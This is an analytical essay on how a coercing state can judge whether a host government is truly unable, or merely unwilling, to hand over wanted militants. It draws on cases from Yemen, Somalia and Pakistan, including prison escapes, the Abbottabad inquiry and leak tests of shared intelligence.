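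A map or a visit can easily give the wrong impression of who controls an area. Hull drove to Marib several times and opened a clinic there, surrounded by young men with rifles on their shoulders, while a local sheikh declared his village a "terrorist-free zone". Government officials could go to such places as guests, but to seize someone they needed the people around him to consent or to be too weak to resist.

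### How a prisoner got out

Once a host state has a suspect in a government jail, it can no longer cite difficult terrain or hostile tribes as reasons it cannot surrender him. On 11 April 2003, ten suspects in the Cole bombing dug through a wall and escaped from a jail in Aden run by the Political Security Organization (PSO), Yemen's leading intelligence agency. They included Jamal al-Badawi, whom Hull calls the ringleader.

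The US embassy had not known that the men were in Aden. It heard of the escape as a rumour from local journalists, and the Interior Ministry gave a "sheepish acknowledgement" only after persistent telephone calls. The ministry's silence could be a sign of collusion, or only of embarrassment. The government published the fugitives' photographs, offered a reward, and detained and then dismissed the PSO's chief in Aden. Hull knew of no proof that the chief was complicit, but thought him guilty of at least gross neglect. This account does not show whether the escape was due to neglect or collusion.

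In a second, larger escape on 3 February 2006, 23 prisoners got out of the PSO's headquarters in Sanaa through a tunnel to a nearby mosque. They included al-Badawi, who was back in custody and serving 15 years.

Published descriptions of the tunnel differ. Government sources first gave its length as 70 metres, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s Great Escape in Yemen*. Interpol, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Interpol* (2006), said it was 140 yards long and had been dug by the prisoners and accomplices outside. Al-Haddad (2006), in *23 Al-Qaeda suspects escape from Political Security Prison*, reported that it was more than 300 metres long and had been dug from the women's prayer yard of the mosque towards the cells. An investigator would want to establish the direction, because prisoners who tunnel out have to hide their tools, their noise and a great deal of earth from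 their guards every day, whereas honest guards could miss a tunnel dug from outside until it broke through the floor.

The way the PSO ran the prison is more incriminating than the tunnel. Hull writes that the PSO let the al-Qaeda prisoners live together and control their own section so fully that they could keep guards out. The PSO also had a warning, because two other militants had already escaped, and the prison's commander and his deputy had lost their posts over it two weeks before the tunnel escape. In July a military court convicted a dozen PSO officers of collusion.

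So some insiders very probably helped, though accounts differ on where they worked. Long War Journal (2007) reported a widespread belief that the culprits were al-Qaeda sympathisers in the Interior Ministry, while the convictions suggest they worked for the PSO.

It is harder to say whether anyone above those officers wanted the prisoners free. Hull reports that Saleh was deeply angry, but Hull had left Yemen by then, and Saleh could have faked his anger. The escapees' later actions are stronger evidence that Saleh did not want them free. Nasir al-Wahayshi and Qasim al-Raymi rebuilt al-Qaeda in Yemen, and the group's early targets were the country's own oil and gas facilities. Letting them go would have endangered Saleh's own revenue, although he might not have foreseen it. The PSO as a whole was not on friendly terms with al-Qaeda either, since al-Qaeda members had bombed its headquarters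 and attacked the homes of its senior officers in 2002.

The evidence best fits a divided state, in which a few officers betrayed a government that was careless about watching them. But a host that wanted the escape could also stage a trial of junior officers, because it would need someone to blame. The convictions would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew how senior the dozen officers were and whether the court had asked who gave them their orders.

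#### Al-Badawi's release

Al-Badawi gave himself up in October 2007. The Yemen Times headline *Al-Qaeda escapee Al-Badawi surrenders after government reduces verdict* (2007) suggests that he received a lighter sentence in return. He promised not to carry out attacks, and the government said it would not hand him to the United States, which was offering $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Hull says the authorities released him to house arrest two days later under a programme for militants who surrendered.

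Yemeni officials were vague about where al-Badawi was. His relatives told Reuters, in a report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, that they had visited him at his home in Aden, and the Interior Ministry did not make clear whether he was in prison or under house arrest. Impunity Watch's *Yemen releases USS Cole plotter* (2007) quotes a Yemeni official saying he was still "under close scrutiny and control of security forces". The White House said it was "dismayed and deeply disappointed", and the United States suspended the signing of a $20.6 million aid package. At the end of the month, the State Department announced that an embassy representative had visited the jail in Aden and "physically laid eyes" on him, according to the Yemen Times' *Al-Badawi still detained* (2007).

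This time al-Badawi left custody because the government let him go home, not because he escaped. By Hull's account, the government locked him up again when the Americans protested. His release was therefore the clearest case of tolerance in Yemen's record.

Weakness may still explain the bargain. The state had failed to catch al-Badawi for twenty months, and promising a light sentence may have been the only way to get him to surrender. JURIST's *Eighth Yemen prison escapee surrenders; USS Cole mastermind still at large* (2006) reported that eight others among the 23 escapees had surrendered within about two months of the escape. A host with few means of arresting people may reasonably offer them leniency instead, but the government could not then claim that it was unable to hold al-Badawi.

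The embassy's visit was a sensible check, but guards can bring a man back to his cell for an inspection and send him home afterwards, particularly if they know the inspectors are coming. A host that agrees to repeated visits without notice therefore gives a better assurance than one that arranges a single viewing. Al-Badawi did get out again at some point. U.S. Central Command's *USCENTCOM confirms the death of Jamal al-Badawi* (2019) reports that an American strike killed him in Marib on 1 January 2019. That was more than eleven years later, so we cannot tell from his death there when he left prison or who let him go.

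### Al-Awlaki and the strikes that Yemen claimed as its own

Anwar al-Awlaki was an American-born cleric whom American officials linked to the attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. In spring 2010 he was hiding in Yemen, reportedly in Shabwah, and the Obama administration had authorised his capture or killing.

Yemen's public position changed several times that year. In April its foreign minister, Abu Bakr al-Qirbi, said that people had always seen al-Awlaki as "a preacher rather than a terrorist", and the government said it was not hunting him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yemen balks at possible US strike on cleric Anwar al-Awlaki*. *Yemen Refuses to Hunt Al-Awlaki for U.S* (Fromm, 2010) reports that al-Qirbi also told Al Jazeera that the Yemeni courts wanted al-Awlaki for questioning. In May al-Qirbi said that al-Awlaki was now wanted for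 his recent terrorist activity, but that only Yemen would try him (Long War Journal, 2010). Later in the year he told an interviewer that al-Awlaki was among the targets of ongoing operations against al-Qaeda (DTiNews).

Yemen made a separate claim that it could not extradite al-Awlaki because its constitution forbids handing over citizens. This claim concerns the transfer, not the force available to seize him. A coercer can check it by reading the constitution and looking at how the host has handled other cases. Al-Qirbi said Yemen had refused earlier American requests for Yemenis who also held US citizenship, so it was at least not inventing a rule for al-Awlaki. American officials took the refusal calmly. In The Washington Times (2010), a State Department spokesman said Washington was encouraged by Yemen's willingness to act against extremists.

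A ban on extradition does not stop a government from arresting someone and trying him at home. But after the al-Badawi case, the Americans had reason to doubt that a man sentenced in Yemen would stay in prison.

The other claim was that Yemen was trying to catch him. Two American diplomatic cables, later published by WikiLeaks, record what Saleh said in private. In September 2009 he told John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, that the United States could carry out its own operations on Yemeni territory, according to Scoop's *Brennan-Saleh Meeting Sep 6, 2009*. That December, missiles and bombs hit suspected al-Qaeda sites in three areas, and Yemen said it had carried out the attacks.

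The second cable, reproduced in Scoop's *General Petraeus' Meeting with Saleh On Security* (2010), describes a conversation on 2 January 2010 in which Saleh complained that cruise missiles were inaccurate. He agreed that American bombers should circle outside Yemeni territory, "out of sight", and strike when they had good intelligence. "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours," he said. His deputy prime minister joked about having just "lied" to parliament about who had fired the weapons. Saleh also remarked that al-Wahayshi and al-Awlaki "may still be alive" after the December strikes.

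So three months before his foreign minister called al-Awlaki a preacher, Saleh spoke of him as someone the bombing might already have killed. Yemen was hiding its cooperation from its own people, the reverse of a pretending host that exaggerates its efforts to please a coercer. Anyone who judged Saleh by his ministers' public statements would have thought him more protective of al-Awlaki than he was.

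Saleh's consent is strong evidence that he was not sheltering al-Qaeda's leaders, but it does not show that his own forces were doing all they could. He lost no soldiers by letting foreign aircraft carry out the strikes, and the September cable records him placing responsibility on Washington. The strikes mainly harmed people living near the targets. Amnesty International found that one of the December strikes killed dozens of local residents.

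#### The help a host accepts

Saleh's requests for help are harder to interpret than his consent to strikes. In the January meeting he brought up helicopters so often that the embassy headed that part of its cable "helicopters, helicopters, helicopters". He wanted twelve armed ones and said they would allow his special forces to capture suspects. He also volunteered a promise not to use them in Saada, the northern region where he was fighting a separate rebellion, probably because he thought the Americans suspected he would.

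But when Petraeus offered to place Americans in the area of operations with live intelligence from aircraft overhead, Saleh refused. He said they would have to stay in the joint operations centre because American casualties would harm future efforts. Petraeus complained that the Yemeni air force had carried out only four of fifty planned training missions with American special forces in the past year, and that Yemeni customs officers were holding up equipment meant for Yemen's own counterterrorism unit.

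A government can use helicopters against any of its enemies. An American with a live picture of the target is useful mainly for catching that target, and he would also see whether the Yemeni troops were trying. A host that is pretending to lack the force will tend to ask for help like the helicopters and avoid help like the American, so Saleh's preferences are mildly suspicious.

But there are innocent explanations. Saleh had seen in 2002 how much trouble an open American role could cause him at home, and foreign soldiers on the ground would have been more visible than a drone. The Americans also caused some of the delay. Saleh pointed out that the United States had supplied 17 armoured vehicles in 2008 and had still not trained his men to use them.

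Yemen's weakness in tribal territory is therefore probably also why al-Awlaki was still free in 2010. How hard Yemen's forces looked for him remains disputed, and Yemen openly refused to extradite him.

### The Islamic Courts' denial

In Somalia, by contrast, the host that faced an American demand had just shown that it was strong. The Union of Islamic Courts, an alliance of local courts with their own militias, won complete control of Mogadishu on 5 June 2006, according to Mapping Militants. It had beaten a coalition of warlords whom the United States was financing.

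Jendayi Frazer, the US assistant secretary of state for African affairs, then asked the victorious Courts for help and named three men Washington wanted: Fazul Abdullah Mohammed, a Comoran; Saleh Ali Saleh Nabhan, a Kenyan; and Abu Taha al-Sudani, a Sudanese. The United States suspected them of taking part in the 1998 bombing of its embassies in East Africa. Sudan Tribune's *US seeks Islamic courts’ help to catch Somali extremists* reported the request.

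The Courts said there was nobody to arrest, not that they were too weak to make arrests. Within days of the Courts taking the city, their chairman, Sharif Sheikh Ahmed, wrote to foreign diplomats: "We categorically deny and reject any accusation that we are harbouring any terrorists." His denial covered "the areas where the courts operate" (Modern Ghana, 2006).

The Courts had just driven the warlords out of Mogadishu, so they could presumably have arrested three men there. If they knew the men were in the city, the denial was a lie to hide their unwillingness to surrender them. But Ahmed's militias had held all of Mogadishu for only a few days, so they may not have known who was there, and his categorical answer cannot have rested on a thorough search. He would have been more believable if he had said he did not know and would look.

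The American case also had a gap. On 13 June, Henry Crumpton, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, told the Senate that a "resilient, enduring, dangerous al Qaeda cell" led by Fazul was operating in Somalia. The Washington Times (2006) contrasted this testimony with a denial by Ahmed, but both could be true because the Courts then held only part of the country. And if the cell was as enduring as Crumpton said, it had been in Somalia before the Courts won, when the warlords the United States was paying were supposed to be hunting such people.

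Later that month, delegates from the Courts repeatedly told an American diplomat in Khartoum that they wanted a US or Western fact-finding mission to come to Mogadishu, according to Scoop's *Somali Islamic Courts Delegates in Khartoum Express*. A host with nothing to hide is somewhat more likely to make such a request. But inspectors would have depended on the militias running the city for their safety and probably for their itinerary, and three men can leave town for a week much more easily than a training camp can be moved. The delegates also badly wanted contact with the US government, so they had a reason to invite a mission whether or not Fazul was in Mogadishu.

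The Courts were not a single body with a single policy. Modern Ghana described Ahmed as relatively moderate, but his senior colleagues included Hassan Dahir Aweys, who was on the American list of terrorism suspects, and Adan Hashi Ayro, a militia commander who had trained in Afghanistan. Ahmed may not have known what Ayro knew. At first Frazer seemed to allow for these differences, calling the Courts a mixture of moderates and hardliners.

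By December she had changed her view. She told reporters that members of al-Qaeda's East African cell now controlled the Courts (Cawthorne, 2006, *U.S. says al Qaeda behind Somali Islamists*). The hardliners may have taken over during those six months. But she made the claim as Washington was condemning the Courts for threatening to attack Ethiopian troops who were protecting Somalia's interim government. A coercing state's account of a host can change with its policy, just as a host's excuses do. By the end of the month Ethiopian and government forces had routed the Courts. The Courts' denial remains disputed, and evidence that they were weak cannot excuse them because they never said they were too weak to act.

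### A government that invited others in

The Transitional Federal Government, the interim government that the Ethiopians had supported, took the opposite position on piracy. Foreign governments had helped set it up in 2004, when Somalia had lacked an effective national government since 1991. In 2008, as attacks on ships off the Somali coast increased and foreigners complained, it agreed that it could not stop the attacks and let other countries try.

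The result was Resolution 1816, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 2 June 2008. It allowed states cooperating with the transitional government to enter Somalia's territorial waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against piracy and armed robbery at sea (United Nations, 2008). According to the UN's announcement, Somalia consented and lacked the capacity to catch pirates or patrol its own waters. In a later resolution, the Security Council noted that the transitional government had asked for international help, and cited a letter from the Somali president thanking the Council for its assistance.

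Somalia's admission that it could not stop the pirates, together with its consent to foreign navies chasing them in its territorial waters, is about as strong as evidence of inability gets. Governments guard their waters closely, and one that was secretly protecting the pirates would have been foolish to let foreign navies in. Outsiders could also check the admission by looking for Somali patrol boats.

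But the transitional government gave up very little by issuing the invitation, since it did not control the waters it was letting others use. It also depended on foreign support and had reason to please its backers. The pirates were not guests, so no Somali leader had to fear, as the Taliban said they did, that his people would overthrow him for betraying one. A host that is just as weak but has more to lose at home may never issue such an invitation, so a coercer should not treat the lack of one as proof that the host is only pretending to be weak.

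The terms of a host's invitation matter as much as the invitation itself. Resolution 1816 let foreign ships pursue pirates up to the beach, but not into the towns where they could go ashore. Saleh would accept American bombers overhead but no Americans on the ground, and the Courts asked for a visit by observers but did not mention letting them arrest anyone. A host that was hiding someone could safely open every part of its territory except the place where he was living, so the coercer should ask for access to that place, at short notice.

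## Checking a state that arrests some wanted men and not others

Pakistan could not plead weakness as easily as Yemen, which could plausibly say that it lacked the force to arrest al-Qaeda's leaders in tribal country. Pakistan had a large army and a powerful intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), and it caught some of the men the United States most wanted. In 2003 it captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the alleged mastermind of the September 11 attacks, in a joint operation with the Americans in Rawalpindi. Yet bin Laden and others lived in Pakistan for years while its government said it did not know where they were.

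When a host has arrested some wanted men, a coercer naturally suspects that it could arrest the rest. The inference is weaker if the rest are harder to reach, since a government that can raid a house in a city may still be unable to take a mountain valley. The most useful comparison is between two targets that are about equally hard to reach, where the host has a reason to protect only one.

### Groups the army fought and groups it left alone

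By 2004 Pakistan had 30,000 troops in South Waziristan, a tribal district on the Afghan border that had once been off limits to them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mixed results for Pakistan's tribal offensive*. After more offensives, the army's spokesman, Major General Athar Abbas, listed Swat, Malakand, South Waziristan and Bajaur as areas the army had taken, according to the Monitor's *Pakistan seizes Taliban and Al Qaeda cave network*.

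By contrast, as of June 2011 the army had not launched an offensive in the adjoining district of North Waziristan for four years. The district was the main base of the Haqqani network, which South Asia Terrorism Portal describes as one of the deadliest Afghan factions fighting the Americans. Lieutenant General Asif Yasin Malik, a senior commander, said that troops would soon move into another border region but that he had no immediate plan to attack North Waziristan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pakistan planning a border offensive* (2011).

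Pakistan gave two explanations. According to Fox News' *Pakistan army denies colluding with insurgents*, Pakistan said it could not open another front because its forces were too stretched by fighting groups that attacked Pakistan. It had also long said that the Haqqani network had never attacked the Pakistani state, according to Salon's *Pakistanis tip off militants again* (2011). Only the first is a claim of inability, since the second is a reason for not wanting to fight.

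Both could be true. An army with too few soldiers has to choose which enemies to fight, and any government would start with the people bombing its own cities. But some critics believed the army wanted to keep the Haqqanis as allies in Afghanistan after the Americans left, and an army with that aim would also have stayed out of North Waziristan. So the pattern of offensives shows whom Pakistan considered its enemies, but not whether it could also have fought the Haqqanis.

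A coercer can learn more by asking for things that need few soldiers. In May 2011 Pakistan agreed to form a joint intelligence team with the CIA, but American officials told Salon that Pakistan had failed to approve the visas quickly. Anger, not an overstretched army, explains the delay, since American forces had just carried out a raid deep inside Pakistan without permission. A small request at a calmer time would have been a fairer test.

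### What Pakistan knew about the house in Abbottabad

In that raid, on 2 May 2011, US Navy SEALs killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, a garrison town about two hours from the capital. He had spent nine years in Pakistan. For nearly six of them he had lived in a compound less than a mile from a military academy, according to ABC News' *Leaked Osama Bin Laden Report Accuses Pakistani Officials of 'Gross Incompetence'* (2013).

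Pakistan's leaders denied knowing that bin Laden was in the compound. The government also said it had been sharing information about the compound with the CIA since 2009, according to Global Issues' *CIA Feared Pakistan Would Alert Bin Laden* (2011). That claim let Pakistan take some credit for the discovery, but it made the denial harder to believe. The ISI could have passed on a suspicion about the house without knowing who lived there, but if it thought the compound was worth reporting to the CIA, it is odd that nobody went to look inside.

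Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, told members of the US House of Representatives that Pakistan was either "involved or incompetent", according to NDTV's *Pakistan either incompetent or involved*. By 2012, when he was secretary of defense, he leaned towards some kind of involvement. He told CBS that somebody must have had some sense of what was happening at the compound, because it was the largest in the area and had 18-foot walls. He also acknowledged that he had no "hard evidence" of this, Naharnet reported.

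Bin Laden's house in a garrison town is weaker evidence that the state was hiding him than it seems. An intelligence service that was hiding him might well have put him there to watch his visitors, but it might also have preferred somewhere less embarrassing. A fugitive acting alone could have chosen a quiet military town because nobody would expect to find him there. Wajahat S. Khan, a Pakistani journalist, said in Harvard Gazette's *Focus on Pakistan* (2011) that he would not be shocked if the ISI did not know, "because they can be that incompetent".

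#### The Commission's answer

Pakistan's government appointed a commission to investigate. It consisted of a Supreme Court judge, a retired police officer, a diplomat and an army general, and it interviewed about 200 people, including bin Laden's family and the head of the ISI. The government kept the report secret until Al Jazeera published a leaked copy in July 2013.

The Abbottabad Commission mostly blamed "culpable negligence and incompetence at almost all levels of the government". It said it "beggars belief" that neighbours, police and intelligence officers had all missed the strange shape of the house, the barbed wire and the lack of visitors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Osama bin Laden's life in Pakistan* recounts another failure, when a traffic policeman stopped bin Laden's car for speeding and bin Laden's guard quickly settled the matter.

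The most useful evidence for judging Pakistan's claim is how hard it looked for bin Laden. The Century Foundation's *Killing bin Laden* quotes the Commission's conclusion that nobody in the government had "systematically checked out or discussed" the repeated accusations that he was in Pakistan. The Commission also found that the ISI had "closed the book" on him by 2005. On this account, Pakistan's leaders were not looking for bin Laden. They could truthfully say that they did not know where he was, but that would not show that they were unable to find him.

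The Commission found no evidence that officials had deliberately shielded bin Laden. But it thought he must have had a support network larger than the two brothers who worked as his couriers and guards, and it would not rule out "plausibly deniable" help from people outside the formal intelligence services. Panetta's two possibilities leave out a third, which is that in a divided state, a few officers could have protected bin Laden while their superiors were merely negligent.

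Outsiders have reason to doubt an inquiry that a host conducts into itself, since a government accused of hiding bin Laden would prefer a verdict of incompetence. But a government that had commissioned a whitewash would probably have published it, and Pakistan suppressed this report. Dawn says the Commission accused the ISI of acting unprofessionally and obstructing other agencies. However, Brookings' *Pakistan's Osama bin Laden Report* notes that the Commission did not name any of those guilty, so readers cannot trace its reasoning from a particular mistake to the officer who made it.

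The leaked text is also in some dispute. The analyst Michael Kugelman said in DW's *The bin Laden report* (2013) that Pakistan's foreign ministry had confirmed it was authentic. Javed Iqbal, the judge who led the inquiry, told Pakistani television that the leak contained none of the inquiry's findings and rested on assumptions, according to International Business Times' *Commission Report Leaked to Al Jazeera Slams Pakistan, U.S*. Both statements could be true if Al Jazeera obtained a real draft that the Commission later changed.

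#### The seized documents

The SEALs carried away computers and other material, which many people hoped would settle whether officials had helped bin Laden. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, of Harvard's Belfer Center, warned against prejudging complicity because the material might contain the answer. A letter in which bin Laden thanked an officer, or complained about one, would have been close to proof of official help.

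No such letter had surfaced by mid-June 2011, when Fox News reported that American officials said there was no evidence yet that senior army or government figures had helped to hide him. When Panetta admitted the following year that he had no hard evidence, his government had had the material for months. The United States might have kept a discovery secret to protect its relations with Pakistan, but at the time it was publicly accusing the ISI of more serious misconduct than carelessness.

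The absence of such a letter counts against a close arrangement between bin Laden and Pakistan's leaders, because he would have had to deal with them repeatedly over six years and would probably have written to someone about it. It is much weaker evidence against help from a single officer, because the officer could have dealt only with the couriers, by word of mouth, and bin Laden might not have known his name.

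#### The people Pakistan did arrest

Within six weeks of the raid, the ISI had arrested five Pakistanis who had given the CIA information beforehand, a Western official told the Associated Press (The Washington Times, 2011). Pakistan's ambassador in Washington confirmed that the authorities had rounded up more than 30 people for questioning. These arrests may suggest, but do not prove, that the ISI could find anyone it wanted in Abbottabad and had chosen not to find bin Laden.

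But the comparison is unfair, because after the raid the ISI knew which house to ask about and could question everyone who had lived near it, whereas before it had a whole country to search. One Pakistani official complained that the informants had betrayed Pakistan by not telling it that someone the Americans wanted was in the compound. A government that had been sheltering bin Laden would have arrested the informants too, so the arrests are better evidence of what made the ISI act quickly than of what it had known.

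The arrest of Umar Patek, an Indonesian involved in the 2002 Bali bombings, is a better comparison. According to New York Times reporting that emptywheel quotes, he was living in Abbottabad under the protection of an al-Qaeda courier until his capture there in February 2011. His capture suggests that Pakistan did not protect all al-Qaeda members in the town. It also gave Pakistan good reason, three months before the raid, to search the town for others.

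### Sharing secrets to see whether they leak

The United States could have tested Pakistan by telling it where bin Laden was and then watching the house. Panetta explained that it did not do so because the Pakistanis "might alert the targets". If they had, the Americans would have confirmed their suspicions about Pakistan but lost bin Laden. In the weeks after his death, they ran much the same test with targets they were willing to lose.

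In mid-May 2011 the US gave Pakistan surveillance video of two suspected bomb workshops. Marc Grossman, the US special representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Michael Morell, the deputy director of the CIA, handed it to General Ashfaq Kayani, the head of the army, and Lieutenant General Ahmed Shuja Pasha, the head of the ISI, according to UPI (2011). One workshop was in a girls' school in North Waziristan and the other in South Waziristan, according to The Express Tribune's *Compromised intelligence* (2011). Pakistani troops reached both on 4 June and found them empty.

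Panetta flew to Islamabad on 10 June and showed Kayani and Pasha a ten-minute video of militants clearing out the buildings. The Americans then told Pakistan where two more workshops were, partly to give it another chance, and watched the sites with satellites and drones. American officials told Salon that the militants left each site with their materials within about a day of Pakistan learning its location, and that Pakistani troops came only afterwards.

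#### The two explanations

American officials agreed that someone had warned the militants but did not agree on who. *Pakistan Officials Colluding With Militants?* (Schifrin and Cole, 2011) reports that Panetta conveyed the CIA's belief that Pakistani security officials had warned them. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, was more careful, saying in an Associated Press interview carried by The Washington Times, "We don't know the specifics of what happened." Other officials suspected junior officers, or the tribal elders whom Pakistan insisted on informing before a raid.

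"There is a suspicion that perhaps there was a tipoff," a Pakistani military official said in Newsday's *Pakistani intelligence leaks suspected* (2011). He added that other sites, including weapons stores, had also been found empty. But a week later the army called the accusation of collusion "totally false and malicious". It said it had raided four compounds, destroyed two that were bomb workshops and arrested some militants. The information on the other two had been wrong, according to Dawn.

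The army gave no dates or exact places, so outsiders could not match its four compounds to the Americans' four. Troops who arrive at a workshop after the militants have emptied it may honestly report that there was never a workshop there. However, explosives leave residue, and an inspector could have swabbed the walls for it.

Pakistan's better explanation for the leak came from an official who admitted that the security services had notified local elders before each raid, because troops could not enter these areas without giving notice. Abbas, the army spokesman, said that this happened only sometimes and that the army never revealed the exact location, according to *Pakistan rejects new U.S. accusation of leaks* (2011). He also pointed out that the same workshops made bombs that killed Pakistani soldiers. If the elders caused the leak, Pakistan was a weak host that had to ask permission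 to enter its own territory, as Yemen's army did at al-Harithi's compound.

#### What would have separated them

The simplest check is the order of events. The Americans said that militants left the first two workshops within 24 hours of Kayani and Pasha receiving the video in mid-May, but the troops did not arrive until 4 June. The elders could have caused that leak only if the army had told them almost immediately, more than two weeks before the raid. An army giving customary notice of its arrival would hardly give it so early. If the American timing is right, the leak from the first two sites probably came from inside the security services. Pakistan could have answered this by saying when it told the elders and whom it told, but Abbas did not say how much notice they received.

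The militants are unlikely to have moved by coincidence. Suppose they left any given workshop once every ten days on average. The chance of a move on the day after the Americans shared its location would be about one in ten, and the chance of four such moves in a row would be one in 10,000. If each pair of workshops moved together, there were only two independent events, and the chance is one in a hundred. It would help to know how often militants abandoned workshops that the Americans had found but not disclosed.

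None of this shows how senior the leaker was. The Americans gave Kayani and Pasha the same video, so they could not tell whose office had leaked. They could have given one location to Kayani alone, another to Pasha alone and a third through ordinary military channels, and then watched which workshop emptied. They did ask Pakistan to keep the locations from the elders and from its own lower ranks. If Pakistan had agreed and the militants had still fled, the suspects would have been few and very senior. If the militants had stayed, the leak would have been lower down, and Pakistan would have had a way to stop it.

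The choice of targets also mattered. At least two of the four workshops belonged to the Haqqani network, which Pakistan already preferred to leave alone. If the Americans had also shared the hiding places of militants attacking Pakistan, and those had emptied too, the likely cause would have been carelessness, because no Pakistani officer had a good reason to warn those militants. If only the Haqqani sites had emptied, someone would have been protecting the Haqqanis in particular.

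As it stands, the workshop test is good evidence that Pakistan's security services leaked information, but it shows little about whether their commanders wanted them to. American officials had already suspected such leaks. According to NDTV, Panetta said in 2020 that the United States had not told Pakistan about bin Laden's house partly because militants had fled after earlier tips.

### Sajid Mir, said to be dead

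Sajid Mir belonged to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. India and the United States accuse him of directing the November 2008 attacks on Mumbai, which killed 166 people. A US court indicted him in 2011, and the US government offered up to $5 million for information about him.

Pakistani authorities said he was dead. Dawn reported that Western governments asked for proof, and that by late 2021 the matter had become a sticking point in Pakistan's dealings with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on terrorist finance. In 2018, FATF had put Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, and banks are more cautious with such countries.

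A claim that a wanted man has died is easier to support than most of a host's other excuses. A host that says it cannot find a man has no obvious way to prove it, but if he has died there should be a grave, a doctor or relatives who buried him, and a laboratory can compare his remains with his family's DNA. The coercer is entitled to ask for such evidence even when it thinks the host is honest, because armies often cannot recover bodies and mistakenly report deaths in good faith. In 2004 Pakistan's military withdrew its own statement that al-Qaeda's intelligence chief had died in the fighting in South Waziristan.

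The request worked in Mir's case. Dawn reported in June 2022 that the authorities had detained him in late April, and that an anti-terrorism court in Lahore had sentenced him in the first week of June to fifteen and a half years in prison for financing terrorism. Pakistani officials cited the conviction in their progress report to FATF. That month FATF found that Pakistan had "substantially completed" its two action plans and ordered a visit to check.

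#### Why the date of his arrest matters

Court papers seen by the Associated Press give a different history, in which police arrested Mir in 2020 and a court in Gujranwala, a different city, sentenced him on 16 May 2022 (The Diplomat, *Pakistani Court Sentences Militant Linked to 2008 Mumbai Attacks*). *The Conviction and Sentencing of International Terrorist Sajid Majeed Mir* (Fazl-e-Haider, 2023) gives the same April arrest as Dawn and dates the announcement of Mir's death to December 2021. But it relies heavily on Dawn's reporting, so it does not independently confirm the April arrest.

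If the arrest was in April 2022, Pakistan arrested the man about four months after declaring him dead. Officials may have believed he was dead, then looked again under pressure from FATF and found him. Or they may have known where he was and detained him when the lie became too damaging. Either way, Pakistan was able to arrest him once it tried, which counts strongly against any claim that it couldn't.

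If the arrest was in 2020, the state was holding Mir while its officials told foreign governments that he was dead. Lack of effort cannot explain that. Either the officials were lying, or the police who held him had not told the officials who dealt with FATF, as can happen in a divided state. A lie would be strange, because FATF wanted to hear of an arrest, but Pakistan may have hoped to avoid American and Indian demands to question him or try him for the Mumbai attacks.

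The 2020 date may also be an error, because somebody could have confused the year the case was opened with the year of the arrest. Police often open a case long before they catch the suspect. Punjab's counterterrorism police, for example, registered two cases in 2020 against Masood Azhar, whom they have never caught. Either the register of the jail where Mir was first held or the record of his first appearance before a judge would settle the question. FATF's inspectors visited Pakistan early that September and could have asked for both.

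They could also have asked to see him. Dawn cited an unnamed source for its report that Mir was in Lahore's Kot Lakhpat jail, and a police official who would not give his name supplied the court papers. Pakistan announced neither the arrest nor the sentence. A government that had arrested him purely for show would normally want publicity, but FATF was the audience that mattered here, and Pakistan could tell it privately. Keeping the news from the public suggests that Pakistan's leaders feared trouble at home, which is some evidence that they had failed to act earlier partly because they were politically unable to.

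#### Arrests that come before reviews

An Indian official said the timing of Mir's case was "clearly aimed" at winning leniency from Western countries at FATF. In April of the same year, a Pakistani court had sentenced Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, to 31 years, also for financing terrorism. Both convictions were the kind that FATF, which monitors terrorist financing, would count, but neither man faced charges over the Mumbai attacks.

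Arrests just before a review show that the host could make them, and that it had not previously thought them worth the trouble. They do not show that the host is insincere in every respect. Most people finish their work shortly before it is due, and courts with a real backlog may speed up the cases foreigners ask about. To establish a pattern, the coercer also needs to count the host's arrests in ordinary months, and it should check whether the prisoners are still in jail after the review.

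### Masood Azhar, said to be somewhere else

The case of Azhar, the founder of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, is a reason to make that later check. India held him in the 1990s and freed him in December 1999 in exchange for the passengers of a hijacked airliner. India blames his group for a 2001 attack on its parliament. Under international pressure, Pakistan then detained him for a year, but it never charged him and released him in December 2002, according to ThePrint's *Taliban rejects Pakistan's claim that Masood Azhar is operating from Afghanistan* (2026). So Pakistan has been able to find and hold him at least once, though after the Mumbai attacks it said it did not know where he was.

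The UN Security Council listed Azhar as a terrorist in May 2019. Pakistan says he escaped across the Afghan border that same month, according to ThePrint's *Kabul rejects Pakistan's claim on Masood Azhar* (2026). Azhar had a reason to flee after the listing, but Pakistan also had a reason to say he had fled. Pakistan convicted him in his absence in 2021, which did not require finding him.

In 2025 Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, a former foreign minister whose party belongs to the governing coalition, told Al Jazeera that Pakistan had been "unable to arrest" Masood Azhar "or identify him". He believed Azhar was in Afghanistan, and said Pakistan could not do there what all of NATO had failed to do. If India shared information that Azhar was on Pakistani soil, he said, "we would be more than happy to arrest him", as quoted in NDTV's *'Pak Doesn't Know Where Masood Azhar Is, May Be In Afghanistan'*.

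Pakistan gave up nothing by making the offer, which left India to search for Azhar. India had good reason to fear that someone would warn him, as someone had warned the militants in the bomb workshops. India could still have used the offer to test Pakistan by sharing a location and watching the place, but it would have had to risk losing track of him.

#### Checking a claim that he has left the country

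Afghanistan's Taliban government says that Azhar is not there, and repeated this in September 2026. It is not very reliable about such matters, given what it once told the Americans about bin Laden. Al-Qaeda's next leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him in July 2022. The Taliban's denial therefore does little to weaken Pakistan's claim that Azhar is in Afghanistan, and Pakistan's own actions are a better guide.

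A government that really believed its most embarrassing fugitive had crossed into a neighbouring country would ask for him in writing. In September 2022 a Pakistani newspaper reported that Pakistan had asked Afghanistan for Azhar in a one-page letter, which suggested he was in Nangarhar or Kunar, two provinces near the border. The Taliban denied that he was there, and a Pakistani foreign ministry spokesperson said the report was "not true" (The Wire, 2022). FATF was to decide the following month whether to take Pakistan off the grey list.

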